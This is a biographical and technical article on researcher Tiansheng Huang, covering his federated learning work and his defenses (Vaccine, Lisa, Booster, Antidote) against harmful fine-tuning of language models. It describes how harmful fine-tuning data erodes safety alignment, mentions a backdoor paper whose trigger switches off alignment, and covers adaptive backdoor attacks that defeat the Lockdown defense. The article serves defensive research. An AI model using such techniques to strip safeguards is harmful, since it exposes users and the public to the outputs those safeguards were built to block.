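# Tiansheng Huang's career and research on harmful fine-tuning

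## Education, posts and collaborators

Tiansheng Huang is a computer science researcher who entered the PhD program at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), in Atlanta, in August 2022. He is best known for four methods, Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and Antidote, that are meant to keep a language model safe when a customer retrains it on new data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a broad survey by researchers outside his group of collaborators, includes Booster, Lisa and Antidote in its short review of such defenses. Before 2024 he worked mostly on distributed computing, and his first publications in that field date from 2019, the year he finished his bachelor's degree.

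Readers of his recent papers need to know a few terms. Safety alignment is training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests. Developers usually do it before releasing a model, Huang notes in his research proposal *Responsible Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular use. In *Booster*, a slide deck for the machine learning conference ICLR, Huang (2025) gives the example of a customer who wants a sarcastic chatbot, one that answers a question about *Romeo and Juliet* by crediting "just some guy named William Shakespeare."

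In fine-tuning-as-a-service, customers upload data and the provider fine-tunes and hosts the model for them. Because the finished model runs on the provider's machines, the provider is responsible for its outputs, as Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surgery*, one of Huang's newest papers. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning on data that includes harmful examples, by intent or accident, which weakens safety alignment. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that a few harmful examples can be enough.

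Federated learning, the subject of most of his earlier work, means training one model across many devices or organizations, called clients, that keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. The server merges the updates and sends the result back for another round.

### Education and internships

Huang spent seven years at South China University of Technology (SCUT) in Guangzhou. Huang's CV lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from September 2015 to June 2019 and a master's from September 2019 to June 2022. Weiwei Lin, who works on cloud and edge computing, supervised the master's. The thesis was titled "Application of Multi-arm Bandit Algorithms in Client Selection of Federated Learning." In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and each turn spent trying an unfamiliar option is one not spent on an option known to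 be good. Client selection is a similar problem because a server can wait for only some of the devices in each round, and it finds out which ones are slow or unreliable by picking them. Huang won China's National Scholarship in 2020 and 2021, during the master's.

The last year of the degree overlapped with two internships under Li Shen at JD Explore Academy, the Beijing research lab of the online retailer JD.com. The first began in June 2021 and ended that September according to Huang's CV, or October according to Huang's homepage. The second ran from March to June 2022. Both concerned personalized federated learning, in which each client gets a model fitted to its own data instead of sharing one model with everyone. Huang worked on reducing the resources these models need, first by training them with most weights set to zero, then by combining that sparsity with low-rank compression, which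 stores a large table of weights as the product of two much smaller ones.

In August 2022 he moved to Georgia Tech's School of Computer Science to work under Ling Liu. For about the first year he continued to work on federated learning, but shifted his emphasis from efficiency to security. He had turned to language models by his third internship, at Dolby Laboratories in Atlanta from May to August 2024, where he worked on repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning had damaged it. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) reports the result. All three of his Dolby mentors, Gautam Bhattacharya, Pratik Joshi and Josh Kimball, are co-authors, and the first version of the paper went online in August 2024.

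Google named Huang a PhD Fellow in October 2025. (The month comes from CU Boulder (2025), which reported on October 24 that one of its own students had received a fellowship and that Google had announced the awards that week.) The fellowship provides funding and a mentor at Google. The 2025 group was large. Google (2025) announced 255 fellows in 35 countries and 12 research domains, with more than $10 million in funding, and counted about 950 fellows over the program's 16-year history. Google's list of recipients places Huang and 15 other students under Privacy, Safety, and Security.

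### Collaborators

Huang's co-authors change as he moves, according to his page on dblp, a computer science bibliography. Several of the early ones last appear in 2022, but Lin and Shen were still publishing with him in 2025.

Lin co-authored Huang's first paper, published in 2019, on where to place copies of data in fog computing, which runs services on machines near the user instead of in a distant data center. Keqin Li and Albert Zomaya joined them for two papers on client selection that went online in 2020. One covers how a server can favor fast clients without excluding slow ones, and the other covers clients that may drop out partway through a round. Zomaya also worked with Huang and Lin on setting processor speeds in edge devices with intermittent power, and Li worked with them on packing virtual machines onto servers.

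Huang's internships at JD led to collaborations with Shen, Yan Sun and Dacheng Tao. Huang wrote with them on personalized federated learning, and Sun led a paper on FedSpeed, a method that reduces the number of exchanges with the server by letting clients train for longer between them. This group overlapped with the earlier one. Lin co-wrote both personalization papers that Huang led, and Shen is a co-author of the study of unreliable clients, along with Lin, Li and Zomaya.

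Huang's regular co-authors at Georgia Tech are Ling Liu, Sihao Hu, Fatih Ilhan and Selim Tekin, and the topics are much more varied. Author order roughly indicates who led each project. Huang is first author on the federated learning defense Lockdown and on nearly all the group's work on harmful fine-tuning. That work includes Vaccine, with Hu and Liu, and Lisa, Booster and the survey, with Ilhan and Tekin as well. Hu led papers on fraud detection for the Ethereum blockchain, on finding flaws in smart contracts, and on PokéLLMon, a language model agent that plays Pokémon battles. Ilhan worked on making neural networks more efficient to run and fine-tune, and Tekin on combining several language models into one system. Huang is a co-author on all of these, and on Ka-Ho Chow's work on image masks that defeat unwanted face recognition. The papers he led cover a much narrower range of topics than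 his full list of publications.

From late 2024, people outside Liu's group began leading papers on harmful fine-tuning, with Huang usually second or third author. Guozhi Liu, who works with Lin at SCUT, wrote *Targeted Vaccine*, a version of Vaccine that treats the model layer by layer, and later *Pharmacist*, on choosing examples for safety alignment. Biao Yi's papers with Huang include one on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants through poisoned training data and activates with a trigger. In this paper, the trigger switches off the model's alignment. Yibo Wang led *Panacea*, which perturbs a model's weights after fine-tuning to recover its safety, and a paper on shortening language models' written reasoning. Shen has co-written papers with Huang and each of these three, so the connection very likely came through the JD internships. Lin and Shen kept working with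 Huang after he moved to Atlanta, and both followed him into research on harmful fine-tuning.

### From systems journals to machine learning conferences

Huang's choice of venues changed sharply, and the change is clearest in the papers on which he is first author. These are the ones that had appeared in a journal or at a conference by the end of 2025, with dblp's dates:

| Year | Subject or method | Venue |
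|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Placing data copies in fog computing | Journal of Signal Processing Systems |
| 2021 | Placing service copies in fog computing | IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics |
| 2021 | Fair client selection | IEEE Transactions on Parallel and Distributed Systems |
| 2022 | Processor speed under intermittent power | IEEE Internet of Things Journal |
| 2022 | Selecting unreliable clients | IEEE Internet of Things Journal |
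| 2023 | Personalized federated learning | Transactions on Machine Learning Research |
| 2023 | Lockdown | NeurIPS |
| 2024 | Vaccine | NeurIPS |
| 2024 | Lisa | NeurIPS |
| 2025 | Booster | ICLR |
| 2025 | Antidote | ICML |

Through 2022 every one of them is in a journal, and four of the five are in journals of the IEEE, the engineering society. From 2023 on they are all in machine learning venues, five of the six at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, the field's three main conferences. It would be natural to put this down to the switch to language models, but the dates don't fit. Both of the 2023 papers are still about federated learning, as is FedSpeed, which went to ICLR the same year. Vaccine, the first of the language model defenses, went online only in February 2024. The venues moved first, then, with the papers that came out of the JD internships, and the subject followed about a year later.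 (He did not leave the older journals entirely. A paper that Guozhi Liu led on federated learning under changing bandwidth came out in an IEEE journal in 2025.)

Huang's homepage lists *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) as an oral, a format ICLR reserves for a small share of accepted papers. The conference proceedings include the paper but do not give its presentation format, so the claim relies on his homepage. The homepage also lists him as a top reviewer for NeurIPS in 2023 and an outstanding reviewer for ICLR in 2024.

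In 2026 Huang co-authored papers at two conferences on language processing. The ACL Anthology, the field's archive, lists both papers on its page *Tiansheng Huang*. One is *H3Fusion*, which Tekin led and presented at EACL, the European conference. It fuses separate models aligned to be helpful, harmless or honest into one, with a gating mechanism that sets how much each contributes. On three benchmarks the fused model outperformed the individual ones by 11.37%.

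The other is Yi's *CTRAP*, at the main ACL conference. Some defenses try to make a model unlearn harmful knowledge. Yi, Huang and their co-authors argue that this can't last, because a generally capable model will quickly relearn whatever the defender removed. So they set a trap during alignment. If later training keeps eroding the model's safety, the model progressively loses its basic language ability and becomes useless to the attacker. Ordinary fine-tuning is not supposed to trigger the trap.

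*Surgery*, a preprint of February 2026 with Guozhi Liu as first author, works during the customer's fine-tuning and starts from a quirk of how language models read text. A model has many attention heads, components that weigh how much each token (a word or piece of a word) should draw on the others, and a head often puts a large share of its weight on a single token, usually the first. That token is an attention sink. Liu and colleagues measured the average weight $\alpha_h$ that each head $h$ gives to the sink, once on harmful answers $X_m$ and once on refusals $X_r$, and took the difference:

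$$d_h = \alpha_h(X_m) - \alpha_h(X_r)$$

About half the heads have a positive difference and half a negative one. The number of positive heads rises slightly with the share of harmful examples in the training data. In a model protected by Lisa, it rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share went from zero to one half. Surgery penalizes each head with a positive difference, which steers the heads toward negative differences while the model learns the customer's task.

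The paper measures Surgery's success by the harmful score, the share of a model's answers to harmful prompts that a classifier judges harmful. Surgery lowered this score by an average of 5.46% compared with Lisa, and by more compared with five other defenses, with similar accuracy on the customer's task. The causal explanation seems less secure than this result. The paper's main finding is that switching off the positive heads makes a model safer, as expected, but one sentence in the same passage reports the reverse. That sentence is probably a slip, since the rest of the argument depends on the main finding. The paper seems not to have found a venue quickly, since *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (October 2026) gives page numbers for *CTRAP* in the ACL proceedings but still cites *Surgery* as a preprint.

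### Current role

*Surgery* lists Huang's affiliation as SCUT and doesn't mention Georgia Tech, so he may have moved, but a single preprint is weak evidence of that. The affiliation may only reflect where the project was based, since most of the other authors are also at SCUT and Lin, his old supervisor, is the corresponding author.

His own pages don't settle the matter. His CV and homepage still describe him as a third-year student, so they date from the 2024–25 academic year. His profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *TianshengHuang*, shows activity from May 2026 or later and lists Georgia Tech as his organization, but people often don't update such details after they move.

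The best evidence is Georgia Tech's notice of his Google fellowship, *CS Student Named Google Ph.D. Fellow*, which describes him as a fourth-year PhD student. That fits a start in August 2022 and an award in October 2025. As of December 2026, there is no readily findable record of a dissertation, a defense or a new job. His last documented role is therefore PhD student at Georgia Tech in late 2025. If he is still enrolled, he is in his fifth year.

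## Distributed computing and federated learning, 2019 to 2023

Huang's first papers were about scheduling, or deciding which machines should store data or run tasks. The two on fog computing concern where to put copies of data (2019) and services (2021). A copy near the user reduces delay but takes up space on a small machine. Huang's CV describes the service problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers because a machine either holds a copy or doesn't. Large problems like this often take too long to solve exactly. He used an ant colony algorithm, which builds many candidate placements and favors the choices found in good ones in later rounds. For edge devices running on renewable power, he used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error. He next worked on client selection, which also involves sharing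 scarce resources among machines with little information about them.

### Choosing clients by speed

In federated learning, the server usually has only some of the clients train in each round, because each one has to download and upload a whole model and bandwidth is limited. The server also has to wait for the last of its chosen clients before it can merge their updates, so a round lasts as long as its slowest participant takes. The obvious policy is to choose the fastest clients every time. FedCS, which Nishio and Yonetani published in 2019, comes close to this by selecting as many clients as can finish before a deadline.

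Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficiency-boosting Client Selection Scheme for Federated Learning with Fairness Guarantee*, object that slow clients then never take part. They argue that this is unfair and hurts the model, which learns nothing from the data on slow devices. They also object that earlier methods assume the server knows in advance how long each client will take.

Their fairness rule is that each client $n$ must take part in at least a share $\beta$ of rounds in the long run. If $R_n(T)$ is the number of the first $T$ rounds that the client can expect to join, then $R_n(T)/T$ must settle at $\beta$ or higher as $T$ grows. The rule is hard to apply directly, since it concerns an endless run of rounds and the server has to choose now. So the server keeps a running debt to each client, which the authors call a virtual queue:

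$$Z_{t+1,n}=\max(Z_{t,n}+\beta-x_{t,n},\,0)$$

Here $x_{t,n}$ is 1 if the client takes part in round $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, so the debt grows by $\beta$ each round and falls by 1 when the server picks the client. As long as the debts grow more slowly than the number of rounds, the rule holds. In each round the server picks the group that minimizes

$$V\max_{n}\{x_{t,n}\tau_{t,n}\}-\sum_{n}Z_{t,n}x_{t,n}$$

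where $\tau_{t,n}$ is the client's response time and $V$ sets how much speed matters compared with debt. (The general technique is Lyapunov optimization.)

In an example with invented numbers, clients A, B and C take 2, 3 and 10 seconds, the server picks two per round, $\beta$ is 0.25 and $V$ is 0.1. All debts start at zero.

| Round | Debt to C | Cost of A and B | Cost of A and C | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
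| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | A and B |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.75 | A and B |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | A and B |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.25 | A and C |

(B and C tie with A and C in these rounds, and the example uses A and C.) Picking C clears its debt, and the cycle repeats, so C is picked in exactly the quarter of rounds it was guaranteed. The average round lasts 4.75 seconds, compared with 3 if the server always picked A and B and about 7.7 if it picked pairs at random.

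In practice the server doesn't know the response times, so it uses a bandit algorithm to estimate them. The paper models a client's time as a linear function of its free processing power, whether it has to load its data first, and the bandwidth it gets. The server fits a separate formula for each client from past rounds, then subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the predicted time. A client that the server has rarely tried gets a large allowance and so looks faster than it probably is, which leads the server to try it. The allowance shrinks as the server gathers more data on that client.

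There are about 77 million ways to choose eight clients from 40. To find the best group without checking them all, the algorithm treats each available client in turn as the slowest one allowed, fills the group with the most indebted clients that are no slower, and compares the resulting groups, of which there are at most 40.

Their experiments used those numbers, 40 clients and at most eight per round, with a guaranteed share of 15%. This is a strong guarantee because it commits six of the eight places on average. They trained image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). The baselines were random selection and a version of FedCS that knew the clients' speeds in advance. The paper gives accuracy as curves, without a table of final figures. Random selection produced the most accurate final models, and FedCS did worse.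 The new method came close to random selection's accuracy with shorter rounds, though its rounds were longer than those of FedCS. Favoring speed more heavily could make training slower overall. In two of the three CIFAR-10 settings, $V=50$ had shorter rounds than $V=20$ but took longer in total, because it neglected slow clients and so needed more rounds.

Huang and his co-authors acknowledge that the guarantee holds only over the long run. In the invented example, raising $V$ to 0.4 would leave C waiting until round 13 for its first turn, and a short training run might be over by then. They also could not work out how much a given amount of unfairness reduces accuracy. If the harm comes from missing data, as they argue, it should get worse as clients' data become less alike, but they found no clear sign of this.

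### Choosing clients that may drop out

Two weeks after that paper went online, so did a second one, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Client Selection for Federated Learning with Volatile Clients*. Here the server sets a fixed deadline and ignores any model that arrives late, so what it needs to learn is which clients will return a model at all. It also drops the debts. Each client instead has a guaranteed minimum probability $\sigma$ of selection in every round, and the server shares out the remaining probability by weight:

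$$p_i=\sigma+\frac{w_i}{W}\,(k-K\sigma)$$

The server picks $k$ of $K$ clients. Each client $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which rises when the client returns a model, and $W$ is the sum of all the weights. A success raises the weight more if the client was unlikely to be selected, which compensates for how rarely the server observes that client. A cap keeps any selection probability from exceeding 1. This method is simpler than keeping debts, and the minimum applies from the first round instead of only in the long run.

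Huang and his coauthors simulated 100 clients, whose chances of finishing ranged from 10% to 90%. One version of their method sets each client's minimum chance of selection to zero for the first quarter of training, to get back as many models as possible, then switches to purely random selection. On CIFAR-10, with different clients holding mostly different kinds of image, it reached 55% accuracy in 631 rounds, compared with 930 for random selection. It finished at 65.5%, well above the 57.8% of FedCS, which always chose the most reliable clients. But its lead over random selection had nearly disappeared by 65% accuracy, which took 2,127 rounds against 2,156, and with evenly spread data it took longer than random selection (650 rounds against 515).

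*A Systematic Literature Review on Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2023) cites both papers. *Fairness-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning* (2023) describes the tradeoff as still open and reports 19.6% higher fairness and 0.73% higher accuracy than the best of four earlier methods. *Emulating Full Participation* (2024) also uses a Lyapunov method but chooses clients by their data distributions, and it reports convergence comparable to training on every client. Choosing clients this way seems better, because Huang's two methods protect the variety of the data only indirectly, by giving every client a turn. His methods are best read as early work.

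### Personalized federated learning

Even when clients are selected fairly, federated learning produces one shared model, which may suit none of them well if their data differ a lot. Huang sought a low-overhead remedy in his two papers on personalized federated learning, both from the JD internships.

In *Achieving Personalized Federated Learning with Sparse Local Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) keep one shared set of weights and give each client a mask, a list of which weights are switched on. A client with half the weights off sends and receives half as much. After each round of local training, the client switches off its smallest active weights and switches on the same number of others, choosing those its own data would change most. Clients with different data come to use increasingly different weights, but they still share what they learn through the weights their masks have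 in common.

The method works well only when clients' data differ. On the most uneven split of CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, it reached 66.9% accuracy. Ditto, which trains a separate personal model alongside the shared one, reached 62.5%, and FedAvg, the standard method of averaging everyone's updates, reached 45.0%. When all clients had similar data, the new method fell to 41.5% and FedAvg rose to 55.7%. Huang and his co-authors attribute the drop to clients with different masks having fewer weights in common and so learning less from each other. Giving every client the same fixed mask raised accuracy to 54.6%, which supports this explanation.

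Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion of Global and Local Knowledge for Personalized Federated Learning*, represent each client's model as the sum $w+p_i$ of a shared low-rank part $w$ and a sparse personal part $p_i$. The idea is that the knowledge clients share is simple enough to compress, and each client needs only a small correction to it. A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix of rank 50, for example, can be stored as 100,000 numbers instead of a million.

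To train the shared part, each client minimizes

$$f_i(w)-\langle\gamma_{i,t},w\rangle+\frac{1}{2\eta_g}\|w_t-w\|^2$$

where $f_i$ is the error on its own data and $\gamma_{i,t}$ is a record of its previous gradient, the direction in which its data pulled the weights. The last term is the proximal term. It charges the client for moving away from the current shared model $w_t$, with a charge that grows with the square of the distance, so that clients with different data don't pull the shared model apart. (Huang later used a term like this to protect language models.) The server then averages the results and applies a proximal step, a different operation despite the name, which shrinks the tables toward low rank. Doing this on the server spares the clients an expensive calculation. A cheaper step of the same kind on each client pushes small entries of $p_i$ to zero.

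On CIFAR-100, the shared part alone was 7.23% more accurate than FedAvg with about half the parameters, and the combined models were 3.52% more accurate than Ditto. Downloads to clients shrank by 38%. Uploads did not shrink, as the paper notes in a footnote, because what clients send back is neither sparse nor low-rank.

*Efficient Personalized Federated Learning via Sparse Model-Adaptation* (2023) extends the sparse approach with a method that learns to generate a model suited to each client's data and hardware. According to the paper, directly training and merging sparse models that differ arbitrarily can hurt performance or prevent training from converging, which is consistent with Huang's poor result on similar clients.

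### Lockdown

All of this assumes that clients are honest. The server never sees the training data and so can't check it, which means a malicious client can plant a backdoor. The client stamps a trigger, such as a small yellow plus sign, on some of its images and labels them all "horse." The merged model then behaves normally on other images but labels any image with the plus sign "horse."

Pruning can remove a backdoor from a centrally trained model by setting the weights that carry it to zero. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried an existing pruning method on a federated model in *Lockdown* and found that it mostly failed. Bringing the attack's success rate down to about 30% meant losing about 35% of ordinary accuracy. The poisoned parts of the centrally trained model stood out because they reacted unusually strongly to changes in their input, but in the federated model they looked much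 like the rest, which Huang and colleagues call poison coupling.

Their answer is to stop attackers from reaching most of the weights in the first place. It reuses the masks from the sparse models paper:

1. Each client gets a mask covering a quarter of the weights and trains only those. By default all clients start with the same mask.
2. After each round the client drops the smallest weights in its mask. Before the next round it adds the same number of new ones that matter most for its own data.
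3. The server averages the updates and repeats.
4. At the end the server counts how many clients have each weight in their masks, and sets to zero any weight with fewer than a threshold, 20 out of 40 in the experiments.

The last step works because honest clients don't need the weights that respond to the trigger. Those weights should appear mainly in the attackers' masks and so receive too few votes to be kept.

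The experiments covered Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, usually with four attackers who had poisoned half their data. Besides FedAvg with no defense, there were four baselines. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbors, and trimmed mean discards extreme values. RFA uses a kind of median, and RLR reverses changes on which clients disagree. These are the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, where attack success is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label:

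| Method | Accuracy, similar data | Attack success, similar data | Accuracy, uneven data | Attack success, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 91.0 | 66.1 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| RLR | 86.3 | 4.3 | 72.9 | 29.5 |
| Krum | 76.4 | 4.3 | 43.4 | 11.1 |
| RFA | 90.8 | 83.7 | 88.3 | 90.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 90.9 | 61.7 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| Lockdown | 90.1 | 7.1 | 86.1 | 3.4 |

Lockdown is the only defense that does well in all four columns, and it cuts communication to a quarter. The TinyImageNet result is much weaker evidence. With similar data, attack success fell from 96.7% to 3.3%, but the model's already low accuracy also fell by about a quarter, from 12.7% to 9.4%.

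Huang and colleagues also tested attacks designed to defeat Lockdown. In one, malicious clients refuse to update their masks and keep the starting mask that all clients shared. When clients had similar data, this attack succeeded 63.5% of the time. Making all masks change faster cut the success rate to 3.5% but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The attack requires only control of the attacker's own device, which most of the literature assumes attackers have, so Lockdown's default settings are not safe under the usual assumptions. In a second attack, malicious clients know which weights will survive the vote and hide the backdoor there. Lockdown can't stop this, though Huang and colleagues think attackers would struggle to get that information. They do not guarantee that Lockdown will stop other attacks designed against it, and they note that the smaller model may not run any faster on current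 hardware.

Huang's CV lists a follow-up called Silencer, for federated learning without a central server, but it had not appeared on dblp by the end of 2025. *Defending the Edge* (2025) and *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) both cite Lockdown among many other backdoor defenses, several of them newer. It isn't clear from these citations whether any newer defense outperforms Lockdown on the tests in the Lockdown paper.

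## Defenses against harmful fine-tuning, from 2024

Huang started publishing on language models in the fall of 2023. Two of the first papers he co-authored, both led by Hu, applied the models to finding flaws in smart contracts (October 2023) and playing Pokémon battles (February 2024). Vaccine, his first paper on safety, also went online in February 2024. Its original title was "Vaccine: Perturbation-aware Alignment for Large Language Model," and a later version added the words "harmful fine-tuning." Lisa, in May 2024, had those words in its title from the start. Antidote followed in August and Booster in September.

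Huang and colleagues sort defenses by when they act. Alignment-stage defenses change the safety training that a provider does before customers fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning-stage defenses change how the provider trains on a customer's data, and post-fine-tuning-stage defenses repair the finished model. They favor acting at the alignment stage because the provider does that training only once for all customers. But the provider has to choose the settings without knowing what customers will upload.

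All four papers use much the same test. The researchers first align a model on harmful questions paired with refusals. Then they fine-tune it on a customer's dataset in which a share $p$ of the examples, called the harmful ratio, are harmful questions with harmful answers. The harmful examples come from BeaverTails, a public dataset whose makers also supply the classifier used to compute the harmful score. The base model is usually Llama2-7B, a 2023 model with seven billion weights. The usual customer task is SST2, labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Other tasks are sorting news articles (AGNEWS), school math problems (GSM8K) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval). To save computing power, the researchers train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, a technique called LoRA.

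### Vaccine

Each layer of a language model represents text as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and passes them to the next layer. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) ran the same alignment examples through a model before and after fine-tuning and measured how far the embeddings had moved. This embedding drift and the harmful score both rose with the harmful ratio. They conjecture that the drift breaks the alignment, because a badly shifted embedding no longer carries the right information about the question.

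Vaccine therefore trains the model to keep refusing while something disturbs its embeddings:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(x_i,y_i;\,w,\epsilon)$$

Here $x_i$ is a harmful question, $y_i$ the paired refusal, $w$ the model's weights and $\epsilon$ a perturbation added to the embeddings at every layer. The loss $L$ is high when the model is unlikely to give the refusal. The inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation of size $\rho$ or less, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses under that perturbation. This should preserve the refusals if a customer's data later shifts the embeddings by a similar amount.

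Finding the worst perturbation exactly would be slow, so Vaccine approximates it by moving a distance $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. This worked better than random noise. With $\rho=2$, the harmful score was 49.0% and accuracy on SST2 was 93.6%, whereas random noise strong enough to lower the harmful score to 53.6% also lowered accuracy to 69.6%.

When 5% of 1,000 customer examples were harmful, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 52.6% to 42.8% and accuracy from 94.8% to 93.0%. When 20% were harmful, it lowered the harmful score by only 3.4 points. The baseline EWC, an older method that limits forgetting by keeping a model near its earlier weights, had a harmful score of 50.6% at every ratio, but its accuracy averaged only 86.3%. Two other baselines did slightly worse than no defense at the 5% ratio: VLGuard, which mixes alignment examples into the customer's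 data, and a penalty on changes in the model's outputs.

A low harmful score doesn't always mean that a model refuses harmful requests. The lowest score in the experiment, 34.2%, came from a model with no safety alignment that was fine-tuned on clean SST2 data. Training on one-word labels hadn't taught the model to answer questions, so when it was asked how to make counterfeit money, it answered "counterfeit," which the classifier counted as harmless.

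Vaccine doubles the time per alignment step, because one pass finds the perturbation and another trains against it. Recomputing the perturbation only every 100 steps removed nearly all of the extra time and raised the harmful score by just 0.6 points. Reports of the extra memory it needs vary widely, from about 0.1 GB for Llama2-7B in the original paper to 1.2 GB in the Booster paper and 21 GB in the Antidote paper. The number of added weights being trained also increased across these three experiments, which may explain some of the difference. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) treats memory as a serious problem and perturbs only selected layers to use less of it.

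### Booster

Vaccine learns only from refusals. Booster also uses harmful answers, so that it can simulate the attack during alignment. To see what the attack does, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on harmful examples alone, and separately on SST2 alone. The harmful examples sharply lowered the model's loss on harmful answers, including ones it had not trained on. SST2 raised that loss slightly. Booster's aim is to make it fall more slowly:

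$$\min_{w}\ f(w)+\lambda\left(h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right)$$

The first term, $f$, is the loss on harmful questions paired with refusals, and $h$ is the loss on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. The inner brackets contain the model after one simulated step of harmful training of length $\alpha$. The large brackets therefore measure how much that step lowers $h$, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that drop.

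Take two candidate models with invented losses, and let $\lambda$ be 5, the paper's default:

| Model | $f$ | $h$ before the step | $h$ after the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 + 5 × 1.0 = 5.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7 |

Before harmful training, Model A is less likely to give harmful answers because its $h$ is higher. Booster still favors Model B, because one step of harmful training removes a quarter of A's protection. The real models showed the same pattern, which Huang and colleagues call strange. Ordinary alignment raised $h$ from about 1.6 to 3.9, and Booster raised it only to 1.7, yet the Booster model was much harder to corrupt.

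TAR, which another group released a month earlier, also simulates the attack but tries to keep $h$ itself high afterward. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar objective, their model collapsed into repeating a single word. Booster avoids the incentive to raise $h$ alone, because a higher $h$ improves its objective only when the drop in $h$ also shrinks.

Across the four tasks, with 10% harmful data, the average harmful score was 14.6% for Booster and 30.0% with no defense. Vaccine averaged 25.2%, and RepNoise, which is designed to turn a model's embeddings of harmful text into noise, averaged 28.1%. Lisa nearly matched Booster at 15.0%, but its average accuracy was lower, at 57.2% compared with 60.7%. Booster was much less effective on AlpacaEval, where its harmful score was 36.7%, compared with 40.7% for no defense and 14.3% for Lisa. It did better on two newer models, cutting the harmful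 score on SST2 from 64.3% to 11.2% for Gemma2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% for Qwen2-7B.

Alignment with Booster took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and used 8.5 GB more memory, because each step computes three gradients. Booster leaves out the second derivatives in the exact calculation to avoid still more computation. A provider could probably accept this one-time increase, but the settings are a bigger worry. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score from 8.3% to 72.4%, far worse than with no defense. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings differ by task, but a provider has to choose them before seeing any customer's task. The researchers did use the same settings for all four tasks in their comparison.

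### Lisa

A provider can also keep training the model to refuse while it learns the customer's task. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) first tried alternating between training steps on alignment data and steps on the customer's data. With 10% harmful data and 500 steps on each, this lowered the harmful score from 51.6% to 46.0%. Steps on alignment data slow down the customer's job, however, so a provider would want fewer of them. With 100 alignment steps for every 900 customer steps, the score rose to 48.4%.

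The trouble, they found, was how far the model moved between switches. During 900 steps on the customer's data it can drift toward weights that suit only that data, and 100 steps of alignment then pull it back only part of the way. Lisa adds a proximal term to each phase:

$$a_{t+1}=\arg\min_{w}\left[f(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-c_t\|^2\right]$$

$$c_{t+1}=\arg\min_{w}\left[g(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-a_{t+1}\|^2\right]$$

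Here $a_t$ and $c_t$ are the weights at the end of the alignment phase and the customer phase in round $t$. The first line is the alignment phase, where $f$ is the loss on alignment data. The second is the customer phase, where $g$ is the loss on the customer's data, including harmful examples. Each phase has a penalty for moving away from the weights where the other ended, and $\rho$ (different from Vaccine's $\rho$) sets the strength of the penalty. Huang and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about the losses, the process converges if $\rho$ is large enough.

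Both parts are necessary. These are averages over harmful ratios from zero to 30%, with 5,000 examples from SST2:

| Training method | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation only | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Proximal term only | 32.5% | 87.0% |
| Lisa (both) | 39.6% | 94.8% |

The proximal term provides most of the safety benefit, but without alternation it keeps the model so close to its starting point that the model learns the customer's task poorly. The aligned model's harmful score was already about 34% before fine-tuning, so Lisa prevented most of the damage from fine-tuning but could not reduce the score below that level. Lisa reduced accuracy more on harder tasks. On GSM8K, it lowered Llama2-7B's harmful score from 52.3% to 36.8%, but accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9%.

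Lisa takes 8.3% longer for the same number of steps and uses 3.1 GB more memory, and the provider incurs this overhead for every customer. It can be combined with an alignment-stage defense such as Booster. On GSM8K, with 5% to 20% of the fine-tuning data harmful, Booster and Lisa each had an average harmful score of 10% to 12% alone and 1.9% together. The combination's accuracy was 13.8%, between Lisa's 12.0% and Booster's 18.1%.

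The proximal term seems to come from federated learning, where Huang had used one to stop clients with different data from pulling a shared model in different directions. Lisa alternates between the alignment data and the customer's data, which resemble two such clients. Huang and colleagues cite federated uses of the term as precedents, including FedSpeed, which Huang co-authored. They don't say that Lisa grew out of that work, so the connection is an inference.

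### Antidote

Antidote, the project from Huang's Dolby internship, is meant to address a weakness in earlier defenses. Huang and colleagues found that Vaccine, Lisa and two defenses by other groups all weakened as the learning rate or the number of epochs increased. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and an epoch is one pass through the data. A provider can't simply keep both low, because some tasks need more training. On GSM8K, an undefended model reached 4.3% accuracy at the lowest learning rate they tried and 23.1% at a rate a hundred times higher.

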